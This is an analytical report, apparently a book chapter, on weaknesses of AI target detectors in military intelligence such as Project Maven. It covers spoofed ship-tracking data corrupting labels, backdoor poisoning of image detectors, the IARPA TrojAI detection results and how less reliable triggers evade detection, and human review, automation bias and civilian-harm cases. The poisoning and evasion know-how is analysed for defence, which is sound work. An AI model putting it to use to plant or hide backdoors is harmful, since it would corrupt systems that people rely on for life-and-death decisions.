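Two of the fishing model's 11 input maps show how many hours other vessels spent in each area according to AIS, so a cluster of displaced tankers would distort the model's input as well as its labels. False AIS can also distort estimates of radar recall. In the example with 1,000 honest ships and 20 invented tracks, the radar detects 950 of 1,020 supposed ships, so its measured recall falls from 95% to 93% although the detector hasn't changed.

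None of these three studies measured how deliberately falsified AIS affects the labels or a model trained on them, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Paolo and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they noted that some ships had reported the wrong length. They judged that this affected only a small fraction of the labels and that neural networks can tolerate some noise.

Tolerating a small share of wrong labels in training data based on AIS, the ships' position signals, can be reasonable when the mistakes are scattered, but spoofing tends to affect particular ships in particular waters. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 2% of the examples of each type of ship are wrong. If all 200 errors fall among 400 tankers that carry sanctioned oil, half the examples of that group are wrong, while the overall error rate is still 2%. Someone could falsify AIS signals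 to poison the training data, but interference meant only to stop drones could do similar harm by accident.

A test would not be difficult. Researchers could take AIS records they trust, shift the positions of 1%, 5% and 10% of the ships, add some invented tracks, and rerun the matching code, which is already public. They could then count the changed labels and retrain the model to see how much worse it performs.

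Until someone does this, the cautious course is to leave out AIS labels from times and places with known interference. This would probably do little harm to the data from 2017 to 2021. But a navy that wants to retrain its detector on the Persian Gulf in 2026 would lose many of the images it most needs, and people labelling by eye could replace only some of them.

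## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

False AIS reports can unintentionally mislabel ships in a training set, but an opponent can also poison the data deliberately. The hardest kind of poisoning to notice creates a backdoor in the model, which has no effect until its trigger appears in an image.

The main public test of methods for finding backdoors is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The best methods tested usually rated backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones, but also raised false alarms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes removing a backdoor without harming the model as an unsolved problem, and adds that attackers do not yet appear to be using hidden triggers outside the laboratory.

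### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors in image classifiers in their 2017 paper *BadNets*, using road signs as an example. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes a simple version. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". A model trained on all the data recognises ordinary stop signs but labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

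A toy model with two cues, each either 0 or 1, shows how training produces this behaviour:

z = 6 × octagon + w × yellow square − 3

score for "stop" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose w starts at 0. A stop sign with a yellow square then has a z of 3 and scores 0.95 for "stop". That score conflicts with the false label, so training lowers w. Once w reaches −6, z is −3 and the score is 0.05, which matches the false label. An ordinary stop sign has no yellow square, so w is multiplied by zero and the score stays at 0.95.

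In a real network, the equivalent of w is spread over many internal numbers, and nobody can simply read it off. The trigger can also be tiny. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) cites experiments in which one altered pixel was enough.

Besides changing the label a detector gives an object, a backdoor can change the boxes it draws. TrojAI's researchers built triggers that add a false box, move a box or delete one. In one of their images, a detector finds every zebra in a herd except the one with a small patch on it. Deletion is the most dangerous of these for AI triage because an image tile without a box never reaches an analyst.

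A backdoor trigger may also be easier to use than an adversarial patch against a detector that works from aerial images. A patch has to exploit an existing weakness in the detector, often with fine detail that blurs at a distance. An attacker who can corrupt the training data chooses what the detector will respond to, which could be a plain coloured panel several pixels wide. But TrojAI's researchers inserted their triggers with software, so their results don't show how well a painted panel would work outdoors.

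The trigger could be something soldiers already wear. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

A normal test measures how often the model is right on new images. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the result. TrojAI's test teams set minimum accuracy levels for the models they released, including the backdoored ones, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have accepted thousands of backdoored models.

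The backdoored model can even score higher than a clean one if the test images come from the same poisoned collection. Suppose 1% of the collection is poisoned, and the developer sets aside a random part of it for testing. Both models get 95% of the ordinary images right. The backdoored model also gives the false answer on the poisoned images, which matches their false labels, so it scores 95.05%. The clean model identifies the objects in those images correctly, but its answers don't match the labels, so it scores 94.05%.

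Testing with possible triggers would help only if the tester guessed the right one. Ten shapes in ten colours at 100 positions already make 10,000 candidates. TrojAI also used textured shapes and colour filters that changed the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one class of object or in one part of the image.

### TrojAI's hidden models

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover repair as well as detection. IARPA assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it, which is realistic for an army that buys its detectors from several companies.

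NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme and put backdoors in roughly half of them. In each round, research teams received some models to develop their methods on and were told which ones had backdoors. They then sent their software to NIST, which ran it offline on models withheld from the teams. The software had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

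The round closest to military triage took place in February 2023. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the models were object detectors, some trained on DOTA_v2, a public collection of aerial images, and others on road scenes with invented traffic signs. One purpose was to test whether backdoor detection methods would work on both kinds of image. Reese and colleagues show an example with the trigger on a roundabout, where a person might mistake it for public art.

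### How the teams' scores changed

At first NIST scored the teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the software gives a clean model a probability p of having a backdoor, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln(1 − p)

Under logarithmic scoring, when the correct answer is no, a predicted probability of 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.105, while 0.999 receives 6.9. One confident mistake therefore adds as much penalty as about 65 answers of 0.1. In a round in August 2020, one team's method had some ability to separate the two groups but averaged a penalty of 6.19, compared with the 0.69 it would have received for answering "50%" every time.

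In response, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and kept them away from 0 and 1. NIST later made the area under the curve (AUC) its main measure. AUC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The change made it easier to see which methods could find backdoors. But a buyer needs a cut-off score to accept or reject each model, and a high AUC does not provide one.

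### Reading the weights and reconstructing the trigger

Most of the successful methods took one of two approaches. The first, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in the numbers inside the model. A team computes statistics such as the average and spread of these numbers in each layer, then trains a second model to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. This is quick and needs no images, but it requires a set of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, and an army would probably have to build both kinds itself.

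Trigger inversion searches for one small change that, when added to many different images, makes the model give the same wrong answer for all of them. It repeats the search for each class and compares the sizes of the changes. If making the model label most objects "bus" takes a change covering 500 pixels, but making it label them "shed" takes only 20, the model may have a backdoor for "shed". The search takes much more computing than weight analysis and works best when the trigger is small and consistent.

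The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in their chapters on the two methods:

| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023, some aerial | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did much worse in the round with aerial images. One version's score fell from 0.96 on the previous set of detectors to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The aerial images may not be the reason, since the round also had a wide variety of triggers, and the scores pool the aerial detectors with those trained on road scenes. Still, an army could not assume that a method with excellent results on ordinary photographs would work on its own detectors.

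Trigger inversion held up better, with an AUC of 0.93, but most of its flags could still be false where backdoors are rare. An AUC of 0.93 is compatible with catching 85% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 15% of clean ones. Maven's team once had more than 1,500 algorithms to choose from. If one of them had contained a backdoor, a method with those error rates would have had an 85% chance of flagging it, but would also have flagged about 225 clean algorithms. In TrojAI, half the models were backdoored, so most flags would have been right.

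Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses, so a flagged model may deserve repair even if nobody tampered with it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop such weaknesses on their own, and call them natural Trojans. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an opponent could exploit this much like a planted trigger. The radar classifiers that identified vehicles from the ground around them have a weakness of this kind.

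An attacker may also be able to hide a backdoor by making it less reliable. Researchers tested four methods that had perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones on models whose triggers worked less often. In the worst case, the AUC fell to about the level of guessing. That test used only 12 models, and in a similar test on question-answering models, the typical drop in AUC was under 0.05. A trigger that works only half the time might still be useful to a missile crew trying to avoid detection.

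### Public images and borrowed models

An opponent can probably poison training data most easily through material that anyone can publish. Developers download the pictures in some large image collections from many different websites. When a site's domain name expires, an opponent can buy it and replace the pictures. The risk is greater for photographs of tanks and ships from the web than for imagery that an army receives directly from its own satellites.

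Developers usually start with a model that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of images, and adjust it with their own. An attacker could download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. *BadNets* showed that a backdoor can survive when a developer retrains the model for a new task. A later attack, BadEncoder, put a backdoor in an image encoder, and it carried over to several models built on that encoder. Encoders pretrained on satellite images would probably carry the same risk, because developers reuse them in the same way.

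It can also be hard to know where a military model came from. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that a small start-up called Xnor.ai kept Google's Project Maven algorithms going after Google left the project. Apple then bought Xnor.ai, which stopped working for Maven. Nothing in this history is sinister, but a buyer trying to trace the training data would have had to follow it through several companies.

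### The people who label the images

Labelling lets outsiders directly influence what a detector learns. In September 2025 the NGA awarded Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, a labelling contract named Sequoia worth up to $708.3 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the contract runs for three years, with an option for four more. When the NGA (2024) invited bids, it called Sequoia its largest labelling effort to date and said the labels would support Maven.

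A corrupt labeller could plant a backdoor without altering any images. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something that already appears in some pictures, such as a red car, and the attacker only gives those pictures a false label. If an algorithm needed 10,000 labelled images and corrupting 1% of them were enough, the attacker would need 100 false labels, which would take less than two hours at one minute each. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks with 1% of the data, and with as little as 0.005% in another setting. However, the 1% example involved a system that recommends products or content, and the share needed for an aerial detector could be different.

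Assigning images to labellers at random is a simple protection. If 50 people share the images, a single corrupt labeller will see about two of the 100 pictures that contain the trigger. The other 98 will get correct labels, which train the model to ignore the trigger. This fails if the attacker is a supervisor, or an intruder who can edit the finished labels. Giving the whole contract to one company makes it easier to enforce good security, but also means one break-in could affect many detectors. These risks come with any labelling contract and are not evidence against Enabled Intelligence.

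### Pictures of the opponent's own forces

An opponent needs no access to the data at all if the army is photographing its vehicles for training. It cannot change the labels, but it controls what the vehicles look like. Suppose it paints a white panel on the roof of every truck in peacetime, and a simple detector learns this rule:

score = 0.5 × white panel + 0.5 × truck shape

A truck with a panel and a shape score of 0.8 gets a detection score of 0.9. When war begins, the crews paint over the panels, and the same truck's detection score falls to 0.4. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the detector misses the truck. Every label in the training set was correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

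This is arguably a prepared distribution shift rather than data poisoning. The distinction matters little to the analyst, but it affects the remedy. Developers could digitally vary the markings in the training images, as they could for striped trucks. The trick also takes planning. Russia had little chance to try it with the tank column that the Americans photographed on the road to Kyiv, but a navy that knows its ships will be watched for years has plenty of time. The example is hypothetical, and the navy would have to accept that its marked ships were easier to find until it removed the marks.

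### Synthetic satellite images

Software can now produce a convincing satellite photograph of an event that never happened, such as a fire at an airfield. When someone shows the image to an analyst or runs a detector on it, the image is a false input, but it does not change the detector, which will work as well as before on genuine images. The best protection is to check the image's source, for example by asking the operator whether the satellite photographed that place at that time.

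A false image can poison a model only if it gets into the training set, which could happen if developers collected war photographs from social media and failed to remove the fakes. A handful of unrelated fakes among 10,000 images would probably do little harm, but a hundred that all showed the same odd marking and had the same wrong label could create a backdoor.

Synthetic images that developers make to fill gaps in their collections carry a different risk, because the image generator also comes from an outside supplier. If someone had tampered with the generator, it could add a trigger to thousands of training images that the developers believed they had made themselves.

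### Keeping records, filtering and repair

TrojAI concentrated on finished models, so its scores are little help in judging how well an army could protect the data. Reese and colleagues recommend careful sourcing of data and checks on where models come from. The basic tool is a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Developers can record the fingerprint of each image and label when they first receive it, then check that it still matches before every training run. This would expose pictures that an attacker swapped through an expired website, but not a label that was false from the start.

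Filtering means searching the training data for poisoned examples. A simple filter could use several other models to identify the object in each training image and send disagreements to a person. It would probably catch a stop sign labelled "speed limit sign", but it would be much less useful against clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters images so slightly that every label still looks right.

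*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested backdoor attacks on segmentation models and found that six representative defences gave limited protection. The attacks succeeded consistently while the models kept their normal performance. They also worked on SAM, a large pretrained model that many developers reuse. The tests used general images rather than satellite images, but an army might well use the same kinds of model.

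Another defence, called STRIP, checks for triggers while the model is in use. It overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answers vary for an ordinary truck, because the overlays make it hard to recognise, but a strong trigger keeps producing the same answer. STRIP suits a classifier better than a triage system facing a deletion trigger. A deletion trigger leaves no box to examine, so the software would have to check the huge number of tiles in which the detector found nothing.

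If an inspection finds a backdoor, the buyer can reject the model or try to repair it. Common repairs include further training on clean images and removing parts of the network that are active mainly when the trigger is present. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in trigger success ÷ original trigger success) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95% to 10%, and normal accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The repair has removed 0.89 of the trigger's success and kept 0.94 of the normal accuracy, and multiplying the two gives a fidelity of 0.84. On a leaderboard for repairing language models, the best entry scored 0.52, about what a repair would get if it halved the trigger's success and left normal accuracy unchanged. Reese and colleagues warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

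For a detector of modest size, it may be safer to discard the model and train a new one on data with a known history, though an army at war may not have time to do this. The army could also run two detectors from suppliers that share neither training data nor a pretrained model. A trigger planted in one would be unlikely to work on the other, but analysts would have to deal with the false alarms from both.

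### Whether anyone has done it

Some evidence supports Reese and colleagues' finding that hidden triggers are not turning up in practice. Researchers used TrojAI's methods to examine models in public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Some models that criminals uploaded to such repositories run malicious code on the user's computer, but this is ordinary malware delivered in a model file. In the reported case closest to sabotage of training, an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, allegedly interfered with the company's model training. This was not a backdoor, and few details are public.

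An opponent has good reasons to use paint, nets or decoys instead of a backdoor, which takes more preparation. To plant a backdoor, the opponent would need access to the right training data, perhaps years in advance, and could not easily check whether the backdoor had survived into the model the army finally used. Maven's developers replaced and retrained many of their algorithms, which might remove a backdoor by accident. The opponent would also have to put the trigger on its vehicles, where a person might notice it.

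The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that military detectors have not been corrupted. Armies keep their detectors secret and would have little reason to announce that someone had corrupted one. Public repositories do not contain classified models, so searching them can't show whether those models are corrupted. A careful opponent would also save a backdoor for an important moment instead of using it every day.

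A backdoor could also go unnoticed after an opponent had used it, because military detectors already miss many targets. At the 60% rate reported for Maven on tanks in Ukraine, a detector would miss four tanks in ten without any sabotage, so one missed tank with an odd marking on its roof would not suggest a backdoor. Five such misses in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4^5) if the misses were independent, but someone would first have to find all five tanks by other means and notice that they had the same marking.

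## Analysts as the check on machine detections

The usual safeguard against a detector's errors is to have an analyst check each flag before anyone acts on it. In a test that a US Army officer described in October 2021, people who checked an AI's flags did better than either the people or the AI alone, and took about an hour instead of more than five. This review can remove false alarms, but the analyst normally doesn't see targets that the detector failed to flag.

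### The 2021 test

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI alone had a precision of 44% and people alone had about 85%. When the AI showed people where to look, their "capabilities to identify what to look for" exceeded 95%, according to Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-assisted targeting at the 18th Airborne Corps. The analysts no longer had to scan 700 square kilometres of imagery, and the job took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

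It is unclear whether the 95% is also precision. If it is, the result is due mostly to the analysts. Of every 100 flags, 44 were real targets, so analysts who kept all 44 could have accepted only two of the 56 false ones. If the 95% is recall, more of the result is due to the AI. The analysts reviewed only what the AI flagged, so it must have flagged at least 95% of the targets. A detector with recall that high would be excellent for triage, and its low precision would hardly matter.

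The time saved suggests that conditions were easy. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each flag can check 360 in an hour, or about one for every two square kilometres. The same area would have produced 7,000 false flags at the rate once reported for Maven in Ukraine, which was ten false detections per square kilometre. Checking them would have taken more than 19 hours, far longer than scanning the imagery by hand.

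O'Callaghan's published remarks don't cover the number of targets, the terrain, or whether anyone had used camouflage or decoys. He was also reporting on his own programme, since his corps had been using a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System (Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

Bloomberg's 2024 figures, about 60% for Maven and 84% for people, come from tests that also involved this corps's analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. These figures may not measure precision, so the rise from 44% to 60% is poor evidence that the detectors improved. There is no figure for Maven and people working together, and no sign that either test included an opponent trying to deceive the system.

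### Targets that never reach the queue

Suppose that the 2024 figures are recall, and that the detector and the analysts make their mistakes independently. The number of tanks they find then depends heavily on how they divide the work:

| Arrangement | Tanks found out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Analysts search everything | 84 |
| Detector searches everything, nobody checks | 60 |
| Detector searches, analysts check its flags | about 50 |
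| Both search everything, and either can report a tank | about 94 |

In the third row, a tank is found only if both the machine and the analyst detect it, so the chance is 0.60 × 0.84. In the fourth, a tank is missed only if both miss it, and the chance of that is 0.40 × 0.16. Even analysts who accepted every real tank in the queue would find only 60.

AI triage, shown in the third row, does worse than having no detector when analysts can search the whole area, but they rarely can. If they have time for only a tenth of it, they will find about eight tanks on their own and about 50 with the detector. Triage is then worthwhile, as long as nobody assumes that an area without flags has no tanks.

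Analysts can look for what the detector misses by checking a random sample of the images it did not flag, but this takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of a million image tiles, the weakened detector left 70 launchers among about 999,000 unflagged tiles. An analyst would have to check nearly 43,000 of those tiles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one launcher. At ten seconds each, this would take about 119 hours. Finding one would not prove that the detector had weakened, because a sample of that size would include a launcher about a third of the time even if the detector had missed only ten.

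Checking tiles that scored just below the cut-off takes less time. If 40 of the missed launchers were among 5,000 such tiles, an analyst could find them in 14 hours. This check would miss a launcher under a good camouflage net, which might score close to zero.

Analysts can also estimate the detector's recall from targets that other sources find. Suppose drone crews come across 20 launchers in an area the detector has already searched, and the detector had flagged six of them. Its recall is about 30%, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The estimate only works if the crews did not use the detector's flags to decide where to fly. It will also be too high if the launchers the crews notice are easier to detect than the rest.

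Laboratory experiments, such as searches for weapons in pictures of luggage, show a prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After answering "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row, they tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

Triage should reduce this problem, because about 8% of the tiles in the queue contain a launcher, compared with one in 10,000 overall. But if the detector deteriorates until only 0.3% of its flags are right, analysts may begin to reject real launchers out of habit. Launchers are even rarer among the unflagged tiles, at one in 14,000, so analysts who check a sample of those tiles will probably underestimate how many the detector missed. Airports deal with the same problem by inserting fake weapons into some of the X-ray images that screeners see. An army could mix old pictures of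 launchers into an analyst's work and count how many the analyst catches.

### Errors that people and machines share

Two checks are often assumed to multiply. If a detector wrongly flags one empty tile in 1,000, and an analyst wrongly accepts one in 100, only one empty tile in 100,000 should get through both. This is true only if the analyst's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's. The general rule is:

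chance of a false target = chance that the detector flags an empty tile × chance that the analyst accepts a tile the detector has wrongly flagged

The analyst's error rate is usually higher on the detector's false flags than on ordinary ground, because the detector has picked out the barns and fuel tankers that look most like launchers. If the analyst accepts 20% of these false flags instead of 1%, 200 of the 1,000 in the earlier example will pass review instead of ten. If the analyst also accepts all 90 real launchers, 31% of the approved targets will be real, compared with the 90% calculated by simple multiplication.

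Misses can overlap too, even when the detector and the analyst both search everything. In this invented case, half of 100 launchers stand in the open and half are under nets:

| Launchers | Detector misses | Analyst misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in the open | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 under nets | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| All 100 | 40% | 16% | about 11% |

Multiplying the two averages, 40% and 16%, gives 6%. The true figure is nearly twice that because the nets make the same launchers hard for both to see.

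An opponent who faces both searches should therefore prefer nets and convincing decoys to paint that confuses a classifier but not a person.

The analyst can also adopt an error directly from the machine. A box marked "launcher" with a score of 0.90 may influence his judgement before he has examined the image properly, even if only a quarter of flags with that score are correct.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

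Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the opposite. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

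Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice on a yes-or-no question disagrees with the first answer about half the time, so people apparently changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with somewhat more background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

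The curve shows how easily people defer, not how often they are wrong to, since switching to a correct answer is a good use of advice. The participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, barely better than chance.

A follow-up study suggests that military personnel do this task differently from the public, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice questions right, and the others got 52%.

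In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, so the chance of following wrong advice was roughly 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. These rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, and the gap widens when they are excluded. If both groups were as accurate as they had been in practice, wrong advice changed the minds of about one in ten cadets and one in three members of the public who had started with the right answer.

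Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of 516 trials, and that this was far more common than automation bias. The counts make this doubtful. The trials appear to include every easy round in which a cadet received AI advice, so the advice was correct in about 258 of them. The researchers recorded 229 of those as rejections, apparently because the cadets did not change their answers. Most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer, so they had no reason to change it.

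Encouragingly, the cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the comparable members of the public. But paying attention to testing only helps if the description is true. A cadet who sensibly trusted a well-tested detector would have no warning that it was now being used on unfamiliar terrain.

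The experiments also differ from triage in ways that probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst normally sees the detector's box first. Asking analysts to label some tiles before the box appears would make their judgement more independent, though it would take longer. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Analysts may therefore find a good detector's rare mistakes harder to catch.

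The error most like a missed launcher is when people fail to act because the machine raises no alert. The follow-up could not test for this either, because everyone who could change an answer had received advice.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003 failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

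### Approving at speed

Kraus reports that an Army officer told Manson he had approved Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer was an artillery targeter who had been sceptical at first, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). He had little way of seeing why Maven had flagged each target.

This is one man's description, and it doesn't show that any of the targets he accepted were wrong. Accepting quickly is reasonable if nearly every flag is correct and easy to recognise. But quick acceptances look the same whether the analyst has checked each picture or stopped checking, so the approvals alone are not evidence that the flags were accurate.

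The pace leaves analysts little time to question a detection. GZERO Media reports that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, which is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Ten analysts working at any given time would have just under three minutes for each. This might be enough to recognise a tank, but it is very little time to find out who is in a car. The figure is Maven's capacity, and actual reviews may be slower.

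Witnesses raised the same concern on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She questioned whether a person supervising several systems could notice and stop a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

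Pentagon policy only partly settles the matter. A 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the witnesses were concerned with an earlier stage, when software influences what people decide to strike.

Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, asked whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards. For triage, an audit would need a record of what the analyst saw, how long they spent on it, whether they accepted the detection and what was really there. With such records, an army could check whether its reviewers reject false detections or accept nearly everything. Oliverio reports that Chapa also thinks it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system recommended something. The record of the analyst's review would still be useful in such cases.

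### A car near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book, which revealed it only in 2026.

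A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but never released the results.

If this account is right, the detector correctly flagged a vehicle on the road that people had overlooked. A correct detection can't show whether the people inside are fighters or farm workers, and the commander had to judge that during a raid. This detection would count as a success in a tally of how often Maven's "vehicle" labels are correct.

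### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the version of his article published by the monitoring group Airwars, quotes Maven's integration lead as calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. These are its counts, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, with deaths per strike worked out from them:

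| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from more deaths per strike. With so few strikes, the change in the bottom row is small enough that it could easily be chance.

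American rules for strikes in Somalia also changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reports that this removed earlier rules requiring near certainty before a strike. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that the changes that year also lowered the level of command needed to approve strikes and the standard of certainty about civilian casualties. Either change could have led to more strikes and deaths without any AI.

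The comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of these changes. About nine months of the "before" period came after the new designation. Operators in Somalia also disconnected Maven's first detectors, so some strikes in the "after" period presumably did not use them. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars collects local reports of civilian harm and gives minimum and maximum figures because sources often disagree. It grades an incident "Fair" if two or more credible sources report it and US forces were probably or certainly active nearby, as an entry in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* explains. For the campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that are graded Fair or that the United States has confirmed, while US forces have confirmed five.

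The two minimums in the table add up to 104, more than the 91 listed for the entire campaign, so the newer analysis probably includes weaker reports, unless Airwars has since added or upgraded incidents. Local reports may also have become easier to collect over the four years. On the other hand, experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

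The figures therefore can't show whether Maven increased or reduced harm. A better comparison, which only the Pentagon could make, would be between strikes with and without Maven's detections in the same months and under the same rules. Bot Mutiny quotes Palantir's reply that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply contains no figures.

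### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that, according to UN and Iranian officials, at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

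Outdated data is a plausible cause, because the school would have looked like part of the base in a record from before the wall went up. Amnesty's images show how the site changed, but not which records the planners used.

AI's role in the strike is no better established. The introduction to an NPR interview with Manson, preserved in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, apparently refers to this strike. It described AI's role as unconfirmed and said the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part. Planners would not have needed a detector to target a fixed building.

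If the record was out of date, a human check might not have helped. An analyst who compared the target with the same record would have found a match, and so would a second analyst. A recent photograph showing the wall might have raised doubts if someone had asked what the wall was for. Software could also warn analysts when nobody has reviewed a site for several years.

### Finding what people overlook

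People who worked on Maven argue that machines can prevent deaths by noticing what people miss. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team later claimed the civilians would have survived if opposition at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another recalled seeing American forces fire on their own side in 2011 and told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

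A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven objected that people who claim AI can reduce civilian harm "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks the answer is simple, because software can quickly spot civilians whom people overlook. But he also notes that faster targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, so the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

The claim about Kabul is impossible to check, because it depends on a detector recognising the civilians in that video and someone acting on the warning in time. The case of the Afghan shepherd is better evidence that a detector can spot a civilian faster than an analyst, although Maven found him in a later replay of the video.

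Still, using a detector to look for civilians near a target that people have already chosen avoids the main weakness of triage. The analyst is watching the same video, so the detector adds a second search without replacing the first. A false alarm may delay a strike by a few seconds while someone looks again. If the detector misses a civilian, the analyst is no worse off than she would be without it, provided that she is still looking for people herself.

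## DARPA's SABER programme and the testing of fielded systems

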